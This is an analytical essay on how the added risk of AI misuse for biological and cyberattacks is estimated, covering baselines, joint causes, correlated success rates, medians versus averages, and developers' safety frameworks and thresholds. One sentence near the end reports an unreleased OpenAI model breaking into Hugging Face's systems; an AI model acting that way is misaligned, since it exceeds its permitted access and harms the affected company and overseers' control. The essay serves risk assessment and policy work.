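Two analysts can agree on every fact and still publish different figures for the risk AI adds, because they compare AI with different things, count different attackers or summarise the same results differently. Some of these choices make the increase look too small and others too large.

### Baselines that move

Suppose the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 0.10% without AI, and developers may release a model only if it adds less than 0.1 percentage points. Ten models come out in turn, and each adds 0.08 points. If developers compare each model with the one before it, all ten pass.

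| Release | Yearly risk afterwards | Added to the previous model's risk | Added to the risk without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | | |
| First | 0.18% | 0.08 points | 0.08 points |
| Second | 0.26% | 0.08 points | 0.16 points |
| Fifth | 0.50% | 0.08 points | 0.40 points |
| Tenth | 0.90% | 0.08 points | 0.80 points |

By the tenth release, the risk is nine times the baseline. If developers had compared each model with a world without AI, the second model would have failed.

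A percentage limit can be even looser. If each new model is allowed to raise the existing risk by half, ten successive models can multiply it by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to this kind of exponential growth. It argues that nobody should justify releasing an open model by comparing it with the previous open release.

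Small increases from one model to the next are also hard to detect. A trial comparing two successive models, with a few dozen people using each, would probably find no significant difference. Ten developers could therefore each truthfully report finding no significant increase, while the total rose ninefold.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, compare this build-up to water heating too slowly for the frog in it to notice. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) adds that people who always compare new models with earlier AI may gradually come to treat an intolerable risk as normal.

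European transport regulators require a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) mentions this rule as a precedent for marginal risk. The rule sounds similar, but it allows no increase in risk, and a new train usually replaces an old one, whereas a new AI model adds to those already in circulation.

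### The case for each baseline

A baseline without AI shows how much AI as a whole has changed the risk, which a government needs to know when it decides how much to spend on protection. It also does not change as models improve. But Murray and colleagues estimate it from historical rates and case studies, which become less relevant every year as terrorism, technology and security change for reasons unrelated to AI. This baseline can also make a new model look responsible for harm that earlier models had already made possible.

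A comparison with the internet is practical because researchers can recruit people and ask them to work with only a search engine. It tests whether a chatbot tells people anything they couldn't have looked up. Peppin and colleagues report that a US commission on biotechnology made this comparison in January 2024 and concluded that language models offered no information that wasn't already online. But searching the internet increasingly means reading AI-written answers, so researchers increasingly have to create an AI-free internet for the comparison, as Hong and colleagues did for their laboratory trial.

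The natural baseline for a single release is the models already available, because withholding one model doesn't remove the others. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open model adds little risk if it only provides what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum is likewise most concerned with models that are more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

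A model can match an existing one and still add risk. Williams and colleagues examine a company that weakens its safeguards because a competitor's equally capable model has weaker ones. The risk of misuse stays the same only if attackers already know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the last one unlikely to hold. The same conditions apply to a new release. For example, a terrorist who has never heard of an obscure open model may well have heard of a famous new model with similar capabilities.

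A baseline that includes models competitors haven't released yet is even harder to justify. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

No single baseline suits every purpose, so developers should at least say which one they use. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends this after finding that developers' safety policies are inconsistent on the point. It also recommends that developers prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable, however much of it they contributed. A baseline set at a fixed date is a reasonable compromise. In Righetti's AI scenario, for example, the comparison group has AI about as good as the best models of 2023, and that standard won't change as newer models appear. It would be best to publish two figures,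 such as "This model adds 0.08 points compared with the last one and 0.80 points compared with a world without AI," so that readers can see both what the release changes and how much risk has built up.

### Causes that need each other

If ten cyberattacks a year each require both AI help and a stolen password, removing either one would prevent all ten. One analyst could therefore correctly attribute all ten to AI, and another could correctly attribute all ten to stolen passwords, even though their shares add up to 200%.

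The same thing happens less neatly in Righetti's model. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to about 5,600 if only science graduates' laboratory skill improves, to 15,000 if only their intent rises, and to 135,000 if both change. Of the 133,000 deaths added by both changes together, undoing only the change in skill would prevent about 120,000, or 90%, and undoing only the change in intent would prevent about 129,000, or 97%.

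The shares exceed 100% because many deaths occur only when both changes happen, and these count towards each share:

deaths counted twice = both changes − skill alone − intent alone + neither

135,000 − 5,600 − 15,000 + 2,000 ≈ 116,000

Each figure is still a good estimate of how many deaths its measure would prevent on its own, but adding them together is a mistake. A government that paid for both measures and credited each with its full effect would expect to prevent 249,000 additional deaths when there were only 133,000 to prevent. It might do better to pay for the cheaper measure and then estimate how many of the remaining deaths the other would prevent.

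An analyst who needs shares that add up to 100% can use the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what a cause adds when it comes first and when it comes last. In this example, it attributes 62,000 deaths to skill and 71,000 to intent. The split is fair in a sense, but it doesn't predict what would happen if somebody removed either cause.

When either of two causes would be enough by itself, the comparison understates what each contributed, because the harm would have happened without it. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who is exposed to asbestos at five mines over a career, when exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. If that excuses one owner, it excuses them all, and nobody is responsible for the death. Courts in some jurisdictions therefore hold every owner liable,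 without applying the usual test of whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct.

AI developers can make the same argument as the mine owners. A commenter on the forum post *marginal risk is bs*, which concerns AI takeover rather than misuse, imagines three developers who each independently have an 80% chance of taking a step that could end in disaster. The total risk is 89.28%, but the third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points. Since the three are alike, each can claim to add only that much, even though their contributions then sum to less than a tenth of the total.

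When several models could give an attacker the same help, comparing one of them with models already released misses the risk they add together. Removing any one of them changes little, so measuring their combined effect requires a comparison with a world that has none of them.

### People who are good at every stage

Multiplying the average success rates for each stage of an attack gives too low an answer if the same people tend to do well at all of them. Righetti explains this with a comparison to surgery. As a rough check on his laboratory success rates, he took a procedure with 14 hard steps and assumed that people get 3% of them wrong, an error rate reported for surgeons:

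(1 − 0.03)¹⁴ ≈ 65%

The calculation treats success at each step as independent of success at the others. But people who succeed at one step are probably more skilled than average, so they are more likely to succeed at the next, just as a surgeon who has succeeded at ten operations is more likely than average to succeed at the eleventh. The true rate should therefore be above 65%.

The same reasoning applies to the operational success rate. Righetti first put it at about 20% for novices in general. One of his calculations assumed four obstacles with a 30% chance of failure at each, which gives about 24%. Another used a database in which individuals had obtained a biological weapon in 10 of 48 attempts. But his equation applies the rate only to people who have already succeeded in the laboratory, and several reviewers of his draft pointed out that these people would be unusually capable or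 determined, so he raised the novices' rate to 50%.

A simple example can produce an adjustment that large. Suppose one person in ten is highly capable and has a 90% chance of success at both the laboratory stage and the operational stage, considered separately. Everyone else has a 10% chance at each. The average success rate is 18% at either stage, and multiplying the two averages gives an overall rate of 3.2%. But half of the people who succeed in the laboratory are highly capable, so 50% of those who succeed in the laboratory also succeed at the operational stage. The true overall rate is 9%, nearly three times the 3.2% estimate.

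Righetti notes that if people succeed in the laboratory mostly by luck, those who pass are no better than anyone else and the rate needs no adjustment. To keep the model simple, he judged the size of the adjustment instead of adding a formal correlation. His tables, with rates of 26% or 33% for novices, don't fully reflect the adjustment.

An analyst who corrects for correlation in the baseline can still overstate what AI adds by using the baseline's operational success rate for the AI case. Suppose AI raises the laboratory success rate of the less capable nine-tenths from 10% to 60%. Now 63% of all people succeed in the laboratory, but only one in seven of those who succeed is highly capable, so the group's operational success rate drops from 50% to about 21%. Overall success rises from 9% to 13.5%, an increase of half. If the analyst kept the 50% rate, the estimate would be 31.5%, more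 than triple the baseline.

Righetti relies on AI's help with planning to make up for the newcomers' lower ability. In the invented example, that help would have to raise the newcomers' operational rate from 10% to 43%, which is a large increase to expect. The problem is probably smaller in his published totals, because a rate of 26% includes little of the upward adjustment.

Correlation affects cyber estimates too. Anterola and colleagues define the probability of passing each stage for attackers who have passed the earlier ones, which is right in principle. But they use the same probabilities for attackers of every skill level and acknowledge that they neglect correlation between stages.

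### Attackers outside the model

Righetti treats his estimate as a lower bound because it covers only lone attackers who try to cause an epidemic. It leaves out terrorist organisations, states, accidents and weapons that don't spread from person to person.

These omissions may matter more for the total risk than for the increase due to AI. People who already usually succeed have little room to improve, which is one reason Righetti concentrated on novices. Several of his sources suggest that expert individuals and moderately well-funded groups could already succeed.

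That argument is about the chance of success, but AI might instead help capable groups do more damage. A model of novices who acquire existing skills can't estimate this effect. Righetti's more severe scenario gives some idea of how strongly expected deaths depend on the damage per attack. The number of capable people is no higher than in his main scenario, but expected deaths are nearly four times as high, mainly because he raises the deaths per epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million.

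Omitting weapons that don't spread probably matters less. Righetti cites a count of nine deaths from terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019. He calculates that it would take more than ten attacks a year, each killing more than 100 people, to reach 1,000 expected deaths a year. Weapons produced on an industrial scale could kill as many people as an epidemic, but he considers such production beyond a lone attacker.

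Calling the result a lower bound also assumes that the figures for lone attackers are right. If they are much too high, the true risk from all attackers could be below the estimate. This is a real possibility, because the intent rate in Righetti's own appendix is much lower.

Analysts can't list the omissions that nobody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that risk analysis infers too much from past events and leaves out catastrophes nobody has imagined. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters independently estimate how likely and how costly each would be. A US government programme already asks insurers to estimate their losses from an invented terrorist attack, specified down to the street corner. Their method should make an analysis broader, but it can't show how much is still missing.

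### Medians and rare disasters

If nine of ten equally credible analyses put expected deaths at 100 a year and the other puts them at 100,000, the median is 100 and the average is about 10,000. Someone who saw only the median would not know that one of the analyses estimated a thousand times as many deaths.

Righetti's published totals are medians, and using averages instead would change the increase from AI as well as the baseline. In his main AI scenario, the 90% interval runs from 1,200 to 305,000 expected deaths a year. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, the average is about 79,000, compared with the published median of 14,000. The same calculation gives an average of about 9,000 for the baseline. AI would therefore add about 70,000 expected deaths a year, nearly six times the 12,000 he reports.

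The average of 70,000 is closer to what a decision-maker needs, because the cost of prevention should be compared with the average loss. But it is much less reliable than the median, because with a lognormal distribution this wide, about half of the average comes from the most pessimistic 5% of results. Small changes in how the analyst treats the worst epidemics can change the average a lot but barely affect the median. It makes sense to publish both figures and explain why they differ.

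Medians are easier to defend for combining the answers of different people. In the survey Righetti used for his intent rates, two respondents implied a rate of one in 1,000. With an average, those two answers alone would have raised the group's figure to at least 29 per million, nearly 300 times the typical answer for people without expert training. A median keeps a few people who misread a question from determining the result, but it also gives little weight to a small minority who happen to be right.

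### When both groups succeed

An uplift trial may find almost no difference because hardly anyone succeeds, with or without AI, as happened in the trial by Hong and colleagues. It may also find almost no difference because nearly everyone succeeds, which would be far more alarming.

Suppose 70% of science graduates completed the laboratory work with only the internet and 72% completed it with AI. The uplift would be 2 percentage points, a fifth of the uplift in Righetti's AI scenario. But his baseline assumes that only 1% of graduates can do this work. If the baseline were 70% instead and his other figures stayed the same, about 3.6 million graduates could carry out an attack, rather than 52,000. The chance that one of them would succeed in a given year would be about 11%, up from 0.16%.

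If people could carry out an attack without AI, safeguards on AI models would do little to reduce the danger. Governments would need defences that work against any attacker. But a summary that gave only the uplift would sound reassuring, and a rule based only on uplift would require no action.

Analysts would also have to reconsider their other inputs. If millions of people had been able to attack for years and nobody had caused an epidemic, people who want to cause one might be even rarer than Righetti thinks, or the trial might have left out whatever stops people in practice.

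A moving baseline can produce a similar result. If 60% of participants succeed with last year's model and 60% with this year's, the new model has no measured uplift, even if only 5% would succeed with the internet alone. Researchers can prevent this misunderstanding by reporting each group's success rate along with the difference. They can also decide before the trial what success rate would be alarming regardless of how the other group does.

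### AI's help to defenders

AI can also reduce the risk of an attack, or the damage an attack does, by helping people find software flaws, notice an outbreak early or develop treatments. An estimate that counts only the help to attackers will overstate AI's net effect on risk, and could show an increase when the total risk has fallen.

In Righetti's main AI scenario, AI helps only attackers. A released virus is as likely to cause an epidemic as in the baseline, and the epidemic kills as many people. If AI also helped defenders enough to cut deaths per epidemic by 30%, expected deaths would be 9,800 a year instead of 14,000, and the increase over the baseline would shrink from 12,000 to 7,800. Better defence would have to cut deaths per epidemic by about 86%, from 2.5 million to roughly 360,000, to cancel the increase.

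Defenses that use AI would have to be ready in time. An attacker can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a health service may take years to buy and install a new system. Which side adopts AI first could matter as much as how much AI eventually helps each side, and a yearly average for some future scenario doesn't reflect that timing.

Harms and benefits should be measured against the same baseline and within the same scope. A developer who counts every treatment that AI has ever sped up, but only the harm that the latest model adds beyond the previous one, will overstate how safe AI is. An estimate of misuse should also leave out the lives that better treatments would save in natural epidemics, although a decision about whether to release a model should count them.

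Whether to subtract the benefits depends on the decision being made. Withholding a model takes it away from both attackers and defenders, so that decision should rest on the net effect. A safeguard that blocks only dangerous requests hinders defenders much less, so little needs to be subtracted from the harm it prevents. Righetti favours such targeted measures and compares them to seatbelt laws, which made driving safer without banning cars. Targeted safeguards are harder to design for cybersecurity, where a request to find a flaw in a program can look the same whether the person asking wants to repair it or exploit it.

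## How developers and lawmakers use the estimate

Righetti estimates that AI able to coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic by less than one percentage point. In most years AI would cause no extra deaths, so the case for acting depends on how much harm an epidemic would do. His model gives 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which he values at about $100 billion.

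That is roughly $8.3 million per death. Agencies such as the US Department of Transportation use values of this kind to decide which safety measures are worth paying for. By the same reasoning, a safeguard that prevented a tenth of the added deaths would be worth up to $10 billion a year, even if it made no visible difference for a decade.

At the same price per death, the median estimates from all 11 of Righetti's reviewers imply a smaller added loss of about $50 billion a year, and those from the six experts imply about $17 billion. Any of these figures would justify spending a good deal on prevention, but the amount depends on which figure is used.

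### Yearly losses and single disasters

Righetti concludes that AI with these capabilities would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main safety policy, defines a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Righetti gives the economic threshold as $100 billion, which is lower than OpenAI's wording suggests, but 12,000 deaths would meet the casualty threshold.

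The comparison is still awkward because OpenAI's definition describes how bad a harm would be, while the 12,000 is an average that already accounts for how unlikely the harm is. Every epidemic in Righetti's model kills more than 10,000 people, so all of them would count as severe harm, with or without AI. A developer still has to decide how much extra probability of such an event is too much, and the definition doesn't help with that.

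California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, sets much lower limits, which apply to a single incident. Anterola and colleagues note that New York's RAISE Act uses the same numbers.

| Figure | People | Money | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti's estimate | 12,000 deaths | About $100 billion | Average added loss per year |
| OpenAI's severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Size of a harm |
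| SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Size of one incident |
| Anterola and colleagues' cyber estimate | | $67.9 billion | Total added loss per year |

An annual loss can be far above $1 billion even if no single incident is large enough to count under SB 53. About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from the two lowest tiers of attackers, whose crimes mostly cost their victims thousands of dollars each. Expected annual deaths can also fall below SB 53's limit when the event itself would far exceed it. If an epidemic that would kill 2.5 million people had a 0.001% chance of happening each year, expected deaths would be 25 a year, half the limit.

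Anterola and colleagues recognize this mismatch and use $1 billion a year only as a rough reference point. They calculate that to get below it, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to the model to about 1.5% of what they would have through an ordinary public service. This target is demanding and moves in proportion to the uncertain $500 billion baseline. Nobody has shown that any existing safeguards meet it.

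A biological risk estimate like Righetti's omits many of the attacks that SB 53 covers. An attack that killed 60 people would exceed the law's threshold, but his model counts only outbreaks with more than 10,000 deaths. So his 1.0% a year does not estimate the chance of an incident as the law defines it, even for lone attackers.

OpenAI now works with both definitions. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet the company's legal duties in California and the European Union, uses the limits in SB 53. The framework covers risks that are "foreseeable and material", but OpenAI attaches no probability to either word. The company also promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it gives no number for those levels.

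The wording of each company's framework matters because SB 53 penalizes developers for failing to follow their own frameworks. Anterola and colleagues point out that developers face no penalty for missing a standard common to all of them, because none exists.

### What the companies compare against

The three leading Western developers each have a threshold for models that could help people with limited skills make biological or chemical weapons. The table compares the versions that Anterola and colleagues examined in July 2026.

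| Framework | What crosses the threshold | Baseline in the wording | Capability or added harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds | None | Capability, with an argument about likelihood of harm |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Meaningful help that lets novices create known threats | Tools available in 2021 | Capability |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Help to attackers with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI (stated for cyberattacks) | Added harm |

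OpenAI's baseline has the advantage of being fixed at 2021, so better free chatbots in later years can't make a new model look harmless. The choice of baseline also affects how to run a trial. In the trial that defines Righetti's scenario, the comparison group has AI from about 2023, which would already provide some of the help that OpenAI's definition counts. The measured difference would therefore be too small for OpenAI's purpose.

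Anthropic has to make a compelling argument that a model does not significantly increase the likelihood of individuals or small teams causing catastrophic harm, but its threshold does not name a baseline for measuring that increase. The company has used the internet as the baseline in its experiments, and Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the internet as the most easily accessible alternative to AI.

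Google DeepMind's wording is the closest to the subtraction that risk analysts perform. It refers to expected harm, a phrase Google DeepMind (2025) used again when it extended its framework to models that manipulate people. Expected harm is the right quantity to estimate because it includes both how many people would attack and how much damage they would do. But it is the hardest to establish, because it depends partly on the intent rate, which no company can measure in a laboratory. The threshold also has no figure for severe scale.

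These differences can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could reach OpenAI's cyber threshold, which concerns what it can do, without reaching Google DeepMind's, which also requires added harm. In biology, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as over its threshold in August 2025, and three months later Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its own. The models themselves may have differed, but outsiders can't easily tell because the companies asked different questions and used different tests.

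A framework can also lack a threshold. Anthropic dropped its unfinished category for cyberattacks in February 2026. Two months later, its Mythos Preview completed the simulated company break-in in six of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. No threshold in Anthropic's policy applied to Mythos Preview, although OpenAI's policy required safeguards for the weaker GPT-5.5. Anthropic could still choose to restrict a model like this, but it hadn't committed to doing so in advance.

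### When a competitor releases first

OpenAI's policy defines two capability levels. A model with High capability significantly increases existing risks, while one with Critical capability creates a new kind of threat. Under a provision headed "marginal risk", OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires at either level if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

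According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model under its revised policy if a rival had already released one. Under its earlier policy, OpenAI had ruled out releasing any model above medium risk.

The argument for the provision is that another company's release can raise the baseline, so that OpenAI's safeguards prevent less misuse. If anyone can download an equally capable model that answers every request, an attacker refused by ChatGPT can use that model instead. ChatGPT's refusals would still hinder legitimate scientists. The experts who forecast that safeguards would remove most of AI's added risk assumed that all the leading developers had them.

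The objection is that standards can fall together. OpenAI included the condition about staying more protective to avoid a race to the bottom, but it only requires OpenAI to be more protective than whichever company prompted the change. If every developer adopted the same rule, the least careful one would in effect set the standard, and the others could settle slightly above it. Each could truthfully report that its own change added little risk, which is the general problem with a moving baseline. Anterola and colleagues add that vague thresholds make this worse, because a company can loosen its practice while still appearing to keep promises similar to its competitors'.

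The provision is easiest to defend when the other model has open weights, because nobody can recall them. The case is much weaker when the competitor runs a closed service. The competitor might repair its safeguards a month later, or a government might force it to, and the baseline risk would fall again. If OpenAI had relaxed its own safeguards in the meantime, its model would then be keeping the risk high. It would be sensible to also require OpenAI to restore its old safeguards when the competitor improves.

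When OpenAI's internal safety group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, one factor it considers is the baseline risk from other companies' deployed models. OpenAI therefore measures a model's capability against the fixed standard of 2021, but judges its safeguards partly against the current risk from competitors' models. The published conditions apply to formal reductions in safeguards, and it is unclear how much weight the group may give to competitors in ordinary decisions.

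### Decisions made without a risk figure

Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is the best-known case of a developer acting on uncertain evidence. The company ran controlled trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for obtaining a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and Anthropic reports that those written with Opus 4 scored much higher and had far fewer critical errors.

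According to Anterola and colleagues, scores with Opus 4 were 1.82 times those of the comparison group. With Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just short of the doubling that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning level. The samples were small and the ratios came without confidence intervals, so the true values could be above or below two. Doubling a plan's score also does not double its chance of success.

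Anthropic also had contrary evidence from a 2024 pilot with eight people doing basic laboratory work, in which it saw no sign that Claude helped. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many think, but such a small pilot with basic tasks can't establish much about either Claude's effect or the importance of tacit knowledge.

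The company could no longer rule out uplift from Opus 4, but it did not conclude that the model was dangerous. It applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. These were narrow and consisted mainly of classifiers, automated filters that check requests and answers and block a small class of harmful information.

Anthropic has applied the same reasoning to later models. Anterola and colleagues report that in April 2026 it treated both Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview as reaching its lower chemical and biological threshold, which concerns known kinds of weapons. It judged that neither had crossed the higher threshold, which concerns helping expert teams with weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

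Anthropic seems less willing to assume that a model has reached the higher threshold. It called the evidence for ruling this out "less clear" for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but kept both models at the lower level. Part of the difficulty is the threshold's wording. Anterola and colleagues report that, in the system card for Opus 4.7, the company conceded that many models already gave the kind of significant help the threshold describes, if it is read very literally. The company argued that this reading missed the risks the policy was meant to address, and said it would probably revise the text. That may well be right, but it is hard for outsiders to check whether a model has reached a threshold that the company itself doesn't read literally.

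OpenAI took a similar precaution against cyberattacks. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It tightened security for work on the model and paused part of that work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that more tests confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. In biology, Anthropic's provisional judgement about the lower threshold had by then stood for more than a year, because biological uplift takes longer to check than whether a model can find software flaws.

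The Astra episode also led OpenAI to start rewriting its policy, much of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which was the other reason for the rewrite. In September OpenAI was still applying the 2025 version of the policy.

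None of these decisions seems to have rested on a published estimate of the risk to society. Anthropic gave no probability or number of deaths when it explained the Opus 4 decision, and acknowledged that its staff disagree about the size of the risk and even about whether anyone can meaningfully estimate it. Its later verdicts on Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview also concern thresholds, and appear to have come without a yearly probability. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from biological and cyber misuse, but its account of the process contains capability tiers and no figures. Righetti's calculation is therefore an example of what developers could publish rather than a description of how they decide.

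### No minimum standard for biology

Anterola and colleagues looked for minimum thresholds that every company could share. For cyberattacks, they propose that a developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model, given a fixed amount of computing power, could complete the whole simulated break-in at a rate distinguishable from zero. The rule doesn't depend on the $67.9 billion figure or any other estimate of harm, and an outside auditor could apply it.

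They found the biological evidence too thin for a comparable rule. They wanted a test that still distinguishes between the best models, that independent groups have validated, and that covers an attack from start to finish. No existing test meets all three requirements. The written planning questions are too easy for current models. Anthropic's trials cover more of the process, but no other group can repeat them.

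Nobody can check these estimates against events, although analysts can do this with estimates of ransomware losses. Asking more experts can make them more careful but can't show that the estimates are right.

Anterola and colleagues describe what a threshold might look like, without setting one. Experts would estimate how much AI improves an attacker's chances at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. The threshold might apply if at least one in ten simulation results showed the overall chance of success at least doubling. The improvement would also have to come at the stages that hold attackers back today, so better answers to easy questions would not be enough. A group of organisations led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research institute, is working on the missing estimates in connection with the European Union's AI law.

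Even with those estimates, the proposal would measure uplift and not the expected harm its authors wanted to use, because it assigns no values to the number of attempts or the deaths per attack. A doubling from one in a million to two in a million would count the same as a doubling from 10% to 20%.

Righetti could estimate the risk even though Anterola and colleagues could not set a limit for it, because a limit has to meet a higher standard. Before a regulator can penalise a company for crossing a limit, two independent auditors should be able to agree that the company has crossed it. Righetti's estimate for the AI scenario is too uncertain for that, with an interval from 0.15% to about 13% a year. A developer choosing safeguards only needs to know whether they are likely to be worth their cost.

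### Precaution or better estimates

A developer that can't rule out a capability can still work out roughly what a safeguard is worth:

value of a safeguard = chance that the model has the capability × added harm if it does × share of that harm prevented

Suppose a developer gives its model a 10% chance of having the capabilities in Righetti's scenario, and safeguards across the industry would prevent half of the added harm. Using his estimate of $100 billion a year in added harm, those safeguards would be worth $5 billion a year. If his estimate were ten times too high, they would still be worth $500 million a year. The safeguards would be valuable even with large errors in the inputs, which is the best argument for not waiting until the inputs improve.

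Waiting would also take a long time, since laboratory trials lag behind the models and better estimates of intent may never arrive. A company can remove a filter that turns out to be unnecessary, but it can't recall an openly released model or undo an epidemic.

Precautions also burden developers and researchers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring of its own research takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and reports great cost and delay from the wider security changes. In biology, much of the burden falls on researchers who have done nothing wrong. In *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026), Steph Guerra, the lead author of a RAND report on safeguards, says that most dangerous thresholds "have not yet been crossed". She still wants several layers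 of protection now, including limits on access to the most easily misused biological data. Her proposal would let legitimate scientists keep their access, which would reduce the burden on them but not remove it.

The evidence supports narrow, reversible measures much more strongly than broad ones. A filter that blocks a small class of requests is justified even if it has only a modest chance of preventing a very large harm. Withholding a model from everyone, or closing off whole areas of biology, would give up far more benefits, and the case for doing so depends on whether the true figure is near the top or the bottom of Righetti's range.

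As models become too capable for the existing tests, companies can rule out less. Under a rule based on what a company can't rule out, every new model then ends up over the threshold, whether or not it would help an attacker, and provisional safeguards become permanent by default. Developers could avoid this by stating, when they apply a precaution, which trial results would lead them to relax it and which would lead them to strengthen it.
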